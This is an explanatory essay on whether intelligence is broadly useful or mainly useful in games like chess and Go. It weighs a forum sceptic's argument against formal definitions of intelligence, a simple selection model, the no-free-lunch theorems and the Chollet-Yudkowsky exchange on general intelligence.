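# Is intelligence useful for most problems, or mainly for games such as chess and Go?

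## The claim that intelligence matters little outside games, and what the word means

Intelligence is, roughly, the mental ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Computer scientists have tried to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, and for much of that time they used chess and Go to measure progress, because a player can win these games by thinking alone. It is less clear how much good thinking achieves elsewhere. Some writers hold that most of what people want, from new medicines to political office, depends on experiments, materials, luck and other people, and that better thinking adds little to any of these. Others hold that intelligence is the ability to find good courses of action, and that this ability is useful almost everywhere.

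Much of the dispute is among people who write about AI, because the answer affects how much a machine cleverer than any human could change the world. An early sceptical article, *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, treated both the promise and the threat of artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn about as wide a range of tasks as a person can) as a myth. In June 2021, a sceptic made a fuller case on LessWrong, an online forum for debate about reasoning and AI, doubting that intelligence is very useful for anything apart from trivial exceptions such as chess and Go.

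### The sceptic's argument

The sceptic starts from a narrow idea of intelligence: conceptual thinking, the kind that people can easily put into words, computer code or mathematics. Sight, movement and fellow feeling lie outside it, although the brain does a great deal of work to produce them. From there the argument has four steps:

1. Science waits on physical processes. Experiments take time, and the equipment for them contains rare materials that someone has to mine, refine and ship. A perfect mind could analyse every result at once and still have to wait days for the next delivery of niobium, a metal that physicists use in superconductors.
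2. Social power goes to insiders. A king may pick the bravest and cleverest of his ten sons as heir, but among his hundred million subjects a million are braver and cleverer still, and he never considers them.
3. People understand other people by resembling them. Someone who wants to impress a colleague imagines being that colleague, and a human brain does this cheaply because the colleague has one too. A different kind of mind would have to build its model of people from scratch, perhaps at a prohibitive cost.
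4. So better thinking gains little. Where nature does not set the pace, other people do. Even a machine as clever as the brightest person and thousands of times as fast might bring only limited improvements, in a small niche of problems.

These examples are weaker than the conclusion. The wait for niobium shows that a physicist spends some time waiting, but better thinking would gain little only if waiting took up nearly all of the time, however cleverly the physicist planned. The king chooses the ablest of his sons, so ability decides which son is chosen, even in a story meant to show how little ability counts. The point about resemblance concerns minds unlike ours and gives no reason to think that a clever human handles people no better than a dull one. The sceptic also cites the history of science, where the number of physicists has grown enormously since 1950 without, on this account,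 a matching growth in discoveries. However, the sceptic professes very little confidence in the whole case and calls the terms of the question blurry.

### Four claims of different strength

The sceptic's case and the debate that followed it mix four different claims. A reader who does not separate them will find the argument absurd at some points and obvious at others.

The uselessness claim, the strongest of the four, is that intelligence is almost useless outside games. The contest claim is weaker: intelligence helps only against other minds, as when a spammer outwits the people who write spam filters. The bottleneck claim is that intelligence helps with many problems but soon meets a bottleneck, an input such as time, material or data that limits progress when the other inputs are plentiful. The limits claim, the mildest, is that intelligence is very useful but not all-powerful.

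The sceptic ends by asserting the uselessness claim, but most of the sceptic's reasons fit the bottleneck claim. The sceptic expects that removing every obstacle to science that consists of thinking would make research somewhat faster, without the runaway growth that some AI forecasters predict. Somewhat faster research would still be a real gain, and in medicine it would save lives.

The sceptic's position changed under questioning. One critic objected that a superhuman mind with only an internet connection could discover unknown flaws in software, hold millions of persuasive phone calls at once and do every remote job. The sceptic answered that filters and usage limits already make mass calling and hacking less effective, that defenders would have equally good tools by the time such a mind existed, and that intelligence therefore works only in zero-sum games against other intelligence,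 where one side's gain is the other's loss. This contest claim fits calls and hacking fairly well, though even there it implies that intelligence is valuable to defenders, who would lose without it. It doesn't answer the point about remote jobs, since an engineer who designs a better pump has no opponent whose losses match the gain.

Later the sceptic also conceded that "useful" is a fuzzy word, and that what one person calls "not super useful" another may call "very useful". The sceptic still had a hunch, but claimed to trust it very little, that few important problems are left for thinking to solve, and still wanted to draw people who believe in the supremacy of intelligence back towards the centre. This position is somewhere between the bottleneck claim and the limits claim.

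These claims call for different evidence. A single clear case in which thinking improved results outside games and without an opponent refutes both the uselessness claim and the contest claim. Hardly anyone denies the limits claim. People mainly disagree about the bottleneck claim, specifically about how large the returns to intelligence are, meaning how much results in a given domain improve when the thinking improves and all else stays the same. A domain is a class of problems with common rules or subject matter, such as chess, drug discovery or politics. The returns may well be large in some domains and tiny in others.

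### Replacing the word

Another critic in the same debate proposed dropping the word "intelligence" and speaking instead of the ability to search a large pool of strategies and select a high-ranking one. A strategy here is any option open to an agent, such as a move, a design, an experiment or a plan.

The method is named after the party game Taboo, in which players must describe a thing without using the obvious words for it. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about AI, illustrates it with the riddle of the tree that falls in an empty forest. One person says the tree makes a sound, meaning vibrations in the air, and another says it doesn't, meaning an experience in someone's head. Once they explain what they mean, they have nothing left to argue about. Doing the same with "intelligence" still leaves questions of fact to settle, but it makes clear what those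 questions are.

In the niobium example, if intelligence is the skill of analysing data, the physicist can't use it until the ship arrives. If it is search and selection, the physicist can also use it to deal with the delay, by finding another supplier, redesigning the experiment around a different metal, ordering earlier next time, or working on a question that existing data can answer. The critic argued that the more strategies the physicist can consider, the more likely it is that one of them is quicker, but conceded that large-scale transport, construction and smelting would probably remain the slowest part of whatever a superhuman mind tried to do. The physical obstacle therefore remains, but the wait isn't fixed, and how much of it would be left under the best plan anyone could find is an open question.

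Another remark from the debate is that the hard part of a problem is usually thinking up new possibilities, a skill nobody understands well, rather than recognising the right answer or evaluating answers quickly. What this implies about intelligence depends on how the word is defined. Someone who equates intelligence with high marks and quick analysis can take the remark as proof that intelligence is not in short supply. If intelligence means search and selection, however, thinking up possibilities is half of it, and the remark supports the view that intelligence is useful for most problems.

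### Four meanings compared

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) recounts how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with a similar dispute over the meaning of "probability". Carnap concluded that the rival theorists meant two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Anyone who argued about probability without saying which they meant was bound to get into difficulties. The debate about the usefulness of intelligence involves at least four meanings of "intelligence".

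The sceptic defines intelligence as conceptual thinking. This definition is fairly definite, but it decides part of the question in advance. If the ability to imagine oneself in another person's place is not intelligence, then whenever a diplomat, a salesman or a general succeeds by understanding people, that success counts by definition as evidence against the usefulness of intelligence. Much the same is true when an engineer succeeds by seeing how a mechanism will move before being able to put it into words.

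Psychologists usually mean something narrower and easier to measure by intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the statistical factor that reflects this tendency is called the general factor, or *g*. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the shape that continues a pattern, track *g* especially closely, and that standard intelligence tests are among the most stable tests in psychology and predict academic performance well. But an IQ score compares a person with other people. The average score is set at 100, however capable the average person is. A study of *g* can therefore show whether the cleverer of two people is likely to earn more or invent more, but not how much both of them owe to abilities that nearly all humans share and no other animal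 has. Thinking could be very useful in two careers even if differences in *g* explained little of the difference between them.

Legg and Hutter wanted a meaning that would apply to a fly, a person or a computer program. From a survey of some seventy definitions they distilled this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

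$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and rewards and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment. The goal is part of it, because the environment hands out the rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour, chance events included, a computer program can describe, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
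- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

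*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the measure as the sum of an agent's performance in all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent that earns a reward of 0.3 in the first environment and nothing in the second therefore scores about 300 times as high as an agent that earns nothing in the first and the full reward of 1 in the second.

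Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but nobody thinks a person who answers 58 is cleverer than one who answers 10.

By this measure, Legg and Hutter rate the intelligence of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as very low. It earned very high reward at chess but could do nothing else, and chess is only one rather complex environment among infinitely many. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Anyone who says that intelligence is useful mainly for chess is using the word in a different sense, because skill at chess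 adds very little to universal intelligence.

The formula is of limited use in settling the dispute. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the formula's major downside is that it is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The formula also weights environments by the length of computer programs, which has no obvious connection with how often a problem comes up in human life or how much anyone cares about it, so "most environments" in Legg and Hutter's sense differs from the sceptic's "most problems". And a high total does not mean that intelligence helps in each environment. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex world in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. Intelligence gives no advantage there, because every policy is perfect, including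 doing nothing.

That leaves search and selection, an old idea in AI research. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes a version from the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes measuring the result by the share of all possible outcomes that the agent would have liked at least as well as the one it got. A smaller share means greater optimization power.

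Search and selection describes a way of working, while Legg and Hutter's measure describes results, as they openly acknowledge. A machine that looked up every response in an impossibly large table would count as intelligent by their measure if it performed well across enough environments, even though it would search only for the right line of the table. This difference matters to whether intelligence is useful. One can ask whether a way of working leads to good results, but the question is empty if intelligence is defined by good results.

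### When the definition contains the answer

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into this problem when he was asked what intelligence is and answered that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains (Patel, 2026, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*). He was told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted the objection, since his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived and "intelligence" another word for power. He thinks power comes more from authority and trust than from scheming. Legg and Hutter mention a similar absurdity in discussing tests for animals, where bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by number of offspring.

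The objection defeats one argument for the usefulness of intelligence. If "intelligence" means success at goals, then "intelligent agents succeed at their goals" is true by definition, and would be true even if careful thought never helped anybody.

The example of Stalin is a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter's formula than to the sentence the formula came from. In the formula, every agent faces the same environments from the same starting point. To compare Stalin with someone else, we would have to put that person in Stalin's place, with the same party, rivals and police, see who did better, and then repeat the comparison in thousands of unrelated situations. We can't infer the result from Stalin's career.

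*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* offers a simpler fix. If Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars, that person can achieve far more goals in far more environments but is no cleverer than before. The chapter therefore divides an agent's power to reach its goals by the resources it uses, and calls the result efficient cross-domain optimization. Yudkowsky had suggested the same division in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), with the effort already spent designing the agent as another possible divisor. This works well for money but less well for the assets that matter most in politics. A loyal following, for example, is a resource if the leader inherited it but an achievement if the leader built it from nothing.

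Another complaint is that the word "intelligence" explains nothing. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu suggests two tests for any sentence that uses the word as an explanation. The first is to delete it. A forecast that an AI will apply its superhuman intelligence, invent nanotechnology and so conquer the world loses no information when shortened to say that the AI will invent nanotechnology and so conquer the world. The second is to replace the word with "magic" and check whether the prediction changes, which it does not in XiXiDu's examples.

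A reader of the essay defended intelligence as an explanation by comparing it to a cheetah's speed. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast leaves out its muscles, but it is still informative because it rules out a head start and lazy competitors. Similarly, saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. The reply is good but limited, because anyone can measure a cheetah's speed before the race, whereas people often infer a general's intelligence from the victories it is supposed to explain.

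Another reader imagined sixteen equally competent generals who each fight four evenly matched battles. On average, one of them will win all four by chance, and will probably have a convincing explanation for it. How strongly four straight victories suggest brilliance depends on how common brilliant generals are. If half of all generals were brilliant enough to win every time, a general with four straight victories would be about 94 per cent likely to be brilliant. If only one in a hundred were that good, the figure would be about 14 per cent. Even a skilled general may be skilled only at war.

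Legg and Hutter give a grimmer illustration of luck. A stranger offers someone twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and the person gets each note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person says yes without hesitation, but this time the stranger responds by shooting them. Someone less intelligent, who hadn't noticed the pattern, might have said no and lived. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice on the evidence available. Intelligence concerns the success one could reasonably expect from a choice, so a single outcome, good or bad, is poor evidence of it.

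A test that avoids these problems has to measure the ability on some tasks and then predict success on others. Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905 had this form. It consisted of thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and counting coins, and the scores predicted how children did at school. This result is informative because the scores could have failed to predict school performance. The score must not include the success it is meant to predict, and the people or machines being compared need roughly equal resources, as the example of Gates's ten billion dollars shows. Writing the predictions down beforehand also helps, as one of XiXiDu's readers recommended, because inventing a story afterwards is much easier than fulfilling a detailed forecast by luck.

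Conceptual thinking and *g* can both be put to such a test, because one can score a person on puzzles without knowing anything about that person's career. Search and selection can too, provided that "high-ranked" means ranked high by the agent's own judgement before the result is in. If it means whatever turned out best, the claim is circular again. Legg and Hutter's measure has to be adapted first. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* observes that the formula still yields a measure when $E$ is a smaller set of environments, so a researcher could score agents on one small set and see whether the scores predict performance on another. With board games as the first set and everything else as the second, the sceptic and the critics could test their disagreement. They would be testing for transfer, the carrying over of skill from the tasks on which an agent learned it to different tasks.

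Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately together with the ability to benefit from the prediction. This definition is helpful here because the debate tends to merge the two abilities. The sceptic's physicist may accurately predict what the experiment will need but be unable to benefit from knowing it until the niobium arrives. In a test that records only the final outcome, the late delivery would look like poor thinking.

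The test needs a wider range of tasks for machines than for people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others, and to mix real insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one domain. A child who counts coins and compares weights well will probably do well at other schoolwork, but if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, we can't assume that a machine that does well on a few tasks will do well on others.

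## How searching and choosing lead to success, and when they cannot

Suppose an engineer has thousands of possible designs for a pump, can build only one, and has to judge them all from drawings. How much better than a random pick will the engineer's choice be? In a simple model, the answer depends on three quantities:

- $n$ is the number of designs that the engineer compares.
- $s$ is the spread of their true quality, measured as a standard deviation. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), about two-thirds of the designs lie within one $s$ of the average.
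- $r$ is the correlation between the engineer's estimates and the true quality. It is 0 if the estimates are no better than guesses and 1 if they put every design in the right order.

Assume that the estimates follow a bell curve too. A design whose estimate is $z$ standard deviations above the average estimate then has a true quality that is, on average, $r \times s \times z$ above the average design. The engineer takes the design with the highest estimate, so the expected gain over a random pick is

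$$\text{gain} = r \times s \times m(n)$$

Here $m(n)$ is the average value of the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean. It keeps rising as $n$ grows, but more and more slowly, from 0 for a single draw to about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

An engineer with $r = 0.5$ who compares 10,000 designs can expect a gain of about 1.9 $s$, while one with $r = 0.9$ who compares only 100 can expect about 2.3 $s$. If the efficiency of the pumps has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the first engineer gains 9.6 points and the second 11.3. The first engineer would need to compare close to 200,000 designs to match the second. Drug companies face the same trade-off when they decide whether to screen more compounds or get better at predicting which ones will work.

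Because the three factors multiply, the returns to intelligence depend on the domain. An improvement in judgement from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.6 $s$ if there are 10 options and 1.5 $s$ if there are 10,000. If any factor is zero, the whole gain is zero, and most objections to the usefulness of intelligence amount to the claim that one of the factors is small:

- People can compare or try only a few options, so $m(n)$ is small.
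- The options hardly differ, so $s$ is small. Nobody gains much by choosing carefully among identical bolts.
- Nobody can judge the options in advance, so $r$ is small. Lottery tickets differ enormously in value and there are millions of them, but no buyer can pick out the winner. Irreducible error, the error that remains however good the forecaster is, puts a ceiling on $r$.

In the niobium example, the sceptic combines the first two objections by assuming that the physicist has few plans to choose from and that they all involve about the same wait.

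But even a small factor leaves some gain. With ten options and $r = 0.5$, the expected gain is 0.77 $s$, which is better than about 78 per cent of the options. The uselessness claim therefore holds only if the factor is close to zero in nearly every domain outside games, whereas the bottleneck claim requires only that the factor stop growing.

The model also shows why a well-chosen option often turns out worse than expected. Suppose each estimate is the true quality plus a random error, and $r$ is 0.5. The best-looking of 10,000 designs will then seem about 7.7 $s$ better than average but turn out to be about 1.9 $s$ better. Someone who trusted the estimate might conclude that careful choice had failed, even though it produced a far better pump than a random pick would have.

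### Optimization in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which starts from the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, expresses success as a rank instead of a gain in quality. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he turns the share into bits by taking a logarithm:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

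An agent that lands in the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent scores 2 bits. In the pump example, a design 1.9 $s$ above average scores about 5.2 bits, and one 2.3 $s$ above average scores about 6.4. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are very rare. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

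Bits measure how rare a result is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will either save the world or destroy it, where setting it correctly takes just one bit. In the model's terms, $n$ is only 2 but $s$ is enormous.

The score also depends on which outcomes one counts as possible. If someone added 990,000 useless pumps to a list of 10,000 designs, every good design would score 6.6 bits more, although none of the designs had improved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with this by assuming a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Choosing the default takes judgement, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact score for the vast majority of real problems.

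One reader objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Someone who tests 1,024 random options and keeps the best one scores about 10 bits, and so does someone who thinks for a minute and finds an equally good option on the first try. Yudkowsky treats effort separately, partly because a problem that is hard for one mind can be trivial for another. This is reasonable for a measure of results, but it means a high score is not by itself evidence of good thinking. Another reader pointed out that a player's influence on the result varies by domain, from none in fair roulette to a little in blackjack and a great deal in chess and Go.

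### Where good options come from

In the model, the engineer chooses from designs that somebody else supplied. A good thinker also generates better options, and the effect can be large. If the average design in the pool improves by one $s$, the final result also improves by one $s$, whatever $r$ and $n$ are. By comparison, an engineer with $r = 0.5$ who goes from 100 designs to 10,000 gains only about 0.7 $s$. A thinker with more varied ideas also has a larger $s$.

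The model makes other simplifications. It treats the options as independent, although 10,000 designs that differ only in paint colour are effectively one design. It assumes a bell curve, but when a few options are far better than the rest, a large pool can be worth much more than the formula implies. It also assumes that the engineer chooses once, whereas people usually try something and use what they learn to think of the next option.

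The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described this last process in 1975. They started from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is, or recognise it if they find it. They answered that a problem consists of a test that a solution must pass and a way of generating candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes. People can often check a proposed answer long before they know how to find one. For example, any chess player can recognise checkmate, even though nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves.

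Time and computing power are limited, so the order in which a problem-solver generates candidates matters a great deal. Newell and Simon used the term "heuristic search" for building and modifying candidates step by step, guided by clues about where a solution is likely to be. They thought intelligence consists in making wise choices about what to do next.

Their example was a simple equation of the form $AX + B = CX + D$. To solve $7X + 3 = 4X + 18$, for instance, one could try random numbers and check each one, which would hardly count as intelligent. Or one could subtract $4X$ and 3 from both sides to get $3X = 15$, then divide by 3 to find that $X$ is 5. The second method needs no luck, because each step uses the form of the equation to decide on the next. It would be just as quick if the answer were 4,318.7, which a random guesser might never hit.

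According to Newell and Simon, intelligence can help only if there is some pattern in where the solutions lie and the problem-solver can detect that pattern and act differently because of it. If solutions are scattered at random, one searcher can do better than another only by luck.

A four-digit combination lock shows how much a search depends on feedback. If the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, a thief has to try about 5,000 of the 10,000 combinations on average, however intelligent the thief is. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, the thief can find the digits one at a time and never needs more than 40 tries, even though the number of combinations is the same.

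### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) makes the case of random scatter precise by proving that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. People often quote the theorem as proof that general intelligence is impossible, so its exact conditions matter.

Let $X$ be a finite set of options and $Y$ a finite set of values. A problem is a function $f$ that assigns a value to every option, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all such functions. A search method picks an option, learns its value, and then uses the values seen so far to pick another option that it has not yet tried. In the form given by Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem is that for any two search methods $a$ and $b$, any number of tries $m$ up to the number of options, any scoring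 rule $c$ and any score $k$,

$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\, c(L(f,m,a))\big) \;=\; \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k,\, c(L(f,m,b))\big)$$

The list $L(f,m,a)$ contains the $m$ values that method $a$ finds on problem $f$, in order. The scoring rule $c$ turns the list into a number, such as the highest value found. The symbol $\delta$ is 1 if this number equals $k$ and 0 otherwise, so each side of the equation counts the problems on which a method scores $k$, and the two counts are always equal. The theorem concerns only the number of distinct options tried, not the time spent thinking between tries.

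The smallest interesting case has three options, each with a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. The searcher wants to find a 1.

| Problem | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Values never fall from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
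| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Each option has the value 1 in four of the eight problems, so every searcher succeeds on the first try in four of them. Cleverness doesn't help on the second try either, because the first result gives no clue about which option to try next. If option 1 turns out to be 0, problems A to D remain, and options 2 and 3 each have the value 1 in two of them. Whatever the order, the searcher finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight problems.

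Now suppose that only the four non-decreasing problems, A, B, D and H, can occur. A searcher who starts with option 3 succeeds at once in three of them, while one who starts with option 1 does so in only one. The first searcher also knows when to give up, because a 0 at option 3 means the other two options are 0 too.

Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when such a restriction matters. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all search methods tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a problem's values among the options always gives a problem in the set. The set of non-decreasing problems is not closed, since shuffling the values of B can produce C or E. Closed sets are rare. Of the 255 non-empty sets that can be formed from the eight problems, 15 are closed, or one in 17. With four options instead of three, 31 of 65,535 are closed.

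Igel and Toussaint give a reason to doubt that the problems people meet in practice form one of these rare closed sets. Real options usually have neighbours, such as two pumps whose pipes differ in width by a millimetre, and neighbours usually have fairly similar values. A set of problems is not closed if the value can't jump from one extreme to the other between neighbours. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for options that vary continuously, like the points on a line, where the theorem does not carry over apart from a few extreme cases.

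### Does the theorem rule out general intelligence?

François Chollet, creator of the widely used machine-learning library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever cleverer machines. Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. In this view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, and intelligence only makes sense in relation to a particular kind of problem.

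Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He accepted the theorem but denied that it matters in our world, where the future resembles the past in ways that a short description can capture. He gave the example of a person who watches a coin and tries to predict the next toss.

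Someone who thinks all sequences of heads and tails equally likely will still put the chance of heads at 50 per cent after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession does better. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it puts the chance of heads at

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at one half before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 1,001/1,002 after a thousand heads and no tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias, whereas a forecaster who always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well with only one kind of coin. People can handle even more kinds of sequence. Given HTTHTTHTT, someone using Laplace's rule will keep putting the chance of heads at about a third, but a person soon sees the pattern and expects H next.

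Yudkowsky concluded that some methods are usefully more general than others, even though none beats chance on purely random sequences. Generality also sacrifices little accuracy. If a coin turns out to be fair, someone using Laplace's rule soon estimates the chance of heads at close to 50 per cent. Yudkowsky compared humans with octopuses in the same way, arguing that people were able to walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because it has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to still apply.

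This reply refutes Chollet's use of the theorem. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, so they dominate the average, and nobody claimed that intelligence would help with them. For example, at most about one in 500,000 bit strings can be generated by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. To apply the theorem to human problems, Chollet would have to show that they are like the average string, but he himself describes an octopus and a human as well suited to particular kinds of problems.

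But a world with structure is not enough to make a given method good. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, complains that people misread the theorem. It was never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely, and showing that they are not doesn't establish which method to use. How well a method does depends on its alignment with the problems it meets, that is, on whether it does well on the ones that come up often. In the example with three options, when only the non-decreasing problems can occur, the searcher who starts at the wrong end succeeds on the first try in one case out of four. This is worse than the same searcher would do with no structure at all, which is four out of eight.

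Wolpert illustrates the point with two scientists who choose from the same set of prediction methods. Both test the methods on new data, but the first then uses the one that did best and the second uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. Wolpert argues that everyone who trusts such tests is therefore assuming something about the world that nobody has managed to write down. He doesn't suggest copying the second scientist, and no real scientist would. Yudkowsky's reply also makes an assumption, that simple patterns will continue, but sceptics about intelligence assume this too when they argue from the history of science or from the usual fate of clever people.

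### How much structure do problems share?

If simple patterns are common in the world, a single method that looks for them might do well in many domains. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this idea on neural networks, programs that learn from examples. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into images, and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. Although the tables had no spatial layout for such networks to exploit, the networks learned to predict the right answers, and the researchers could prove limits on how badly they would do on new cases. They also found that the language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with a short description, and that even untrained language models gave such sequences higher probability.

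This is good evidence that quite different datasets have something in common that one kind of method can exploit. But researchers tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so their datasets may be more orderly than the problems people face. The experiments also concern prediction from a fixed set of examples, where the answers are already in the data. A searcher, by contrast, has to decide what to try next, and each try uses time or other resources.

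For search, the benefit of simplicity is less certain. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replaced the assumption that all problems are equally likely with a weighting that favours simple problems, like the one in Legg and Hutter's formula. They proved that some search methods then do better than others, which is the "free lunch" in the title. But they also proved that the expected number of tries needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever the method.

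This is because a problem can be simple to describe and still very hard to solve. The four digits that open the silent combination lock describe it completely, but a wrong guess gives no hint about them. Everitt and colleagues call such problems needles in a haystack. They warn against reading too much into their result, because the share of options a searcher must try could be as small as one in $2^{100}$, and two methods could still differ enormously in speed. Even so, their proof shows that simplicity alone doesn't make a problem easy to search. The searcher also needs some sign that one failed attempt was closer than another, like the clicks of the other lock.

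A more recent argument against general intelligence relies on the theorem and on the fact that resources are limited. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that a system that puts its energy into a few tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over countless tasks. They think humans only feel general because they can't see their own blind spots, and note that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen plays badly compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to this kind of argument, saying that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

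Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right about the sliver, but this matters little for the usefulness of intelligence, because the sliver may contain most of the problems that anybody cares about. They also hold that an intelligence need not be general to be extremely useful, and they praise the human ability to learn new skills quickly. Their point about energy is more serious, since it doesn't require all problems to be equally likely. Another sceptic similarly argues that no single organism could outdo all of deep-sea vent bacteria at withstanding heat, tardigrades at surviving hardship and packs of orcas at hunting. The usual answer is that such trade-offs are unavoidable only for something already close to the limit of what is possible. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and the theorem doesn't show that humans are near that limit.

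How much a generalist loses by not specialising depends on how much the tasks have in common. Learning to design pumps also helps with designing engines if the same physics and habits of testing apply to both. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting in themselves, because nobody needs a mind that does well in every environment, only in most. But it raises the possibility that generalising is very hard for some other reason, and that the blind spots of people and institutions are symptoms of this. The mathematics does not rule this out. If pump design and diplomacy have little in common beyond the fact that the future resembles the past, someone who gets better at one will have to learn the other almost from scratch. But if the same ways of breaking a problem into parts and learning from near misses work in both, better thinking should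 raise $r$ in both.

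## What chess and Go have that most problems lack

Few activities suit a searcher as well as chess and Go. Six features of these games help to explain why:

- The players know the rules, so they know exactly what each legal move will do to the board. A doctor treating a poorly understood disease can't list every possible treatment, or be sure what any of them will do.
- Both players see the whole board. In wage talks, neither side knows the worst offer that the other would accept.
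- Anyone who loses can set up the pieces and start again. A government that loses a war can't return to the day before it began.
- Simulation is cheap and exact. A computer can play a whole game in its memory, and the result is as valid as one on a wooden board. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks have to follow patients for years.
- Everyone agrees on the result. Ten years after a school reform, people may still dispute whether it worked, partly because they wanted different things from it.
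- The ladder of skill is long, so a good player can nearly always meet a much better one. Adding up a restaurant bill has a very short ladder, because nobody can improve on the correct total.

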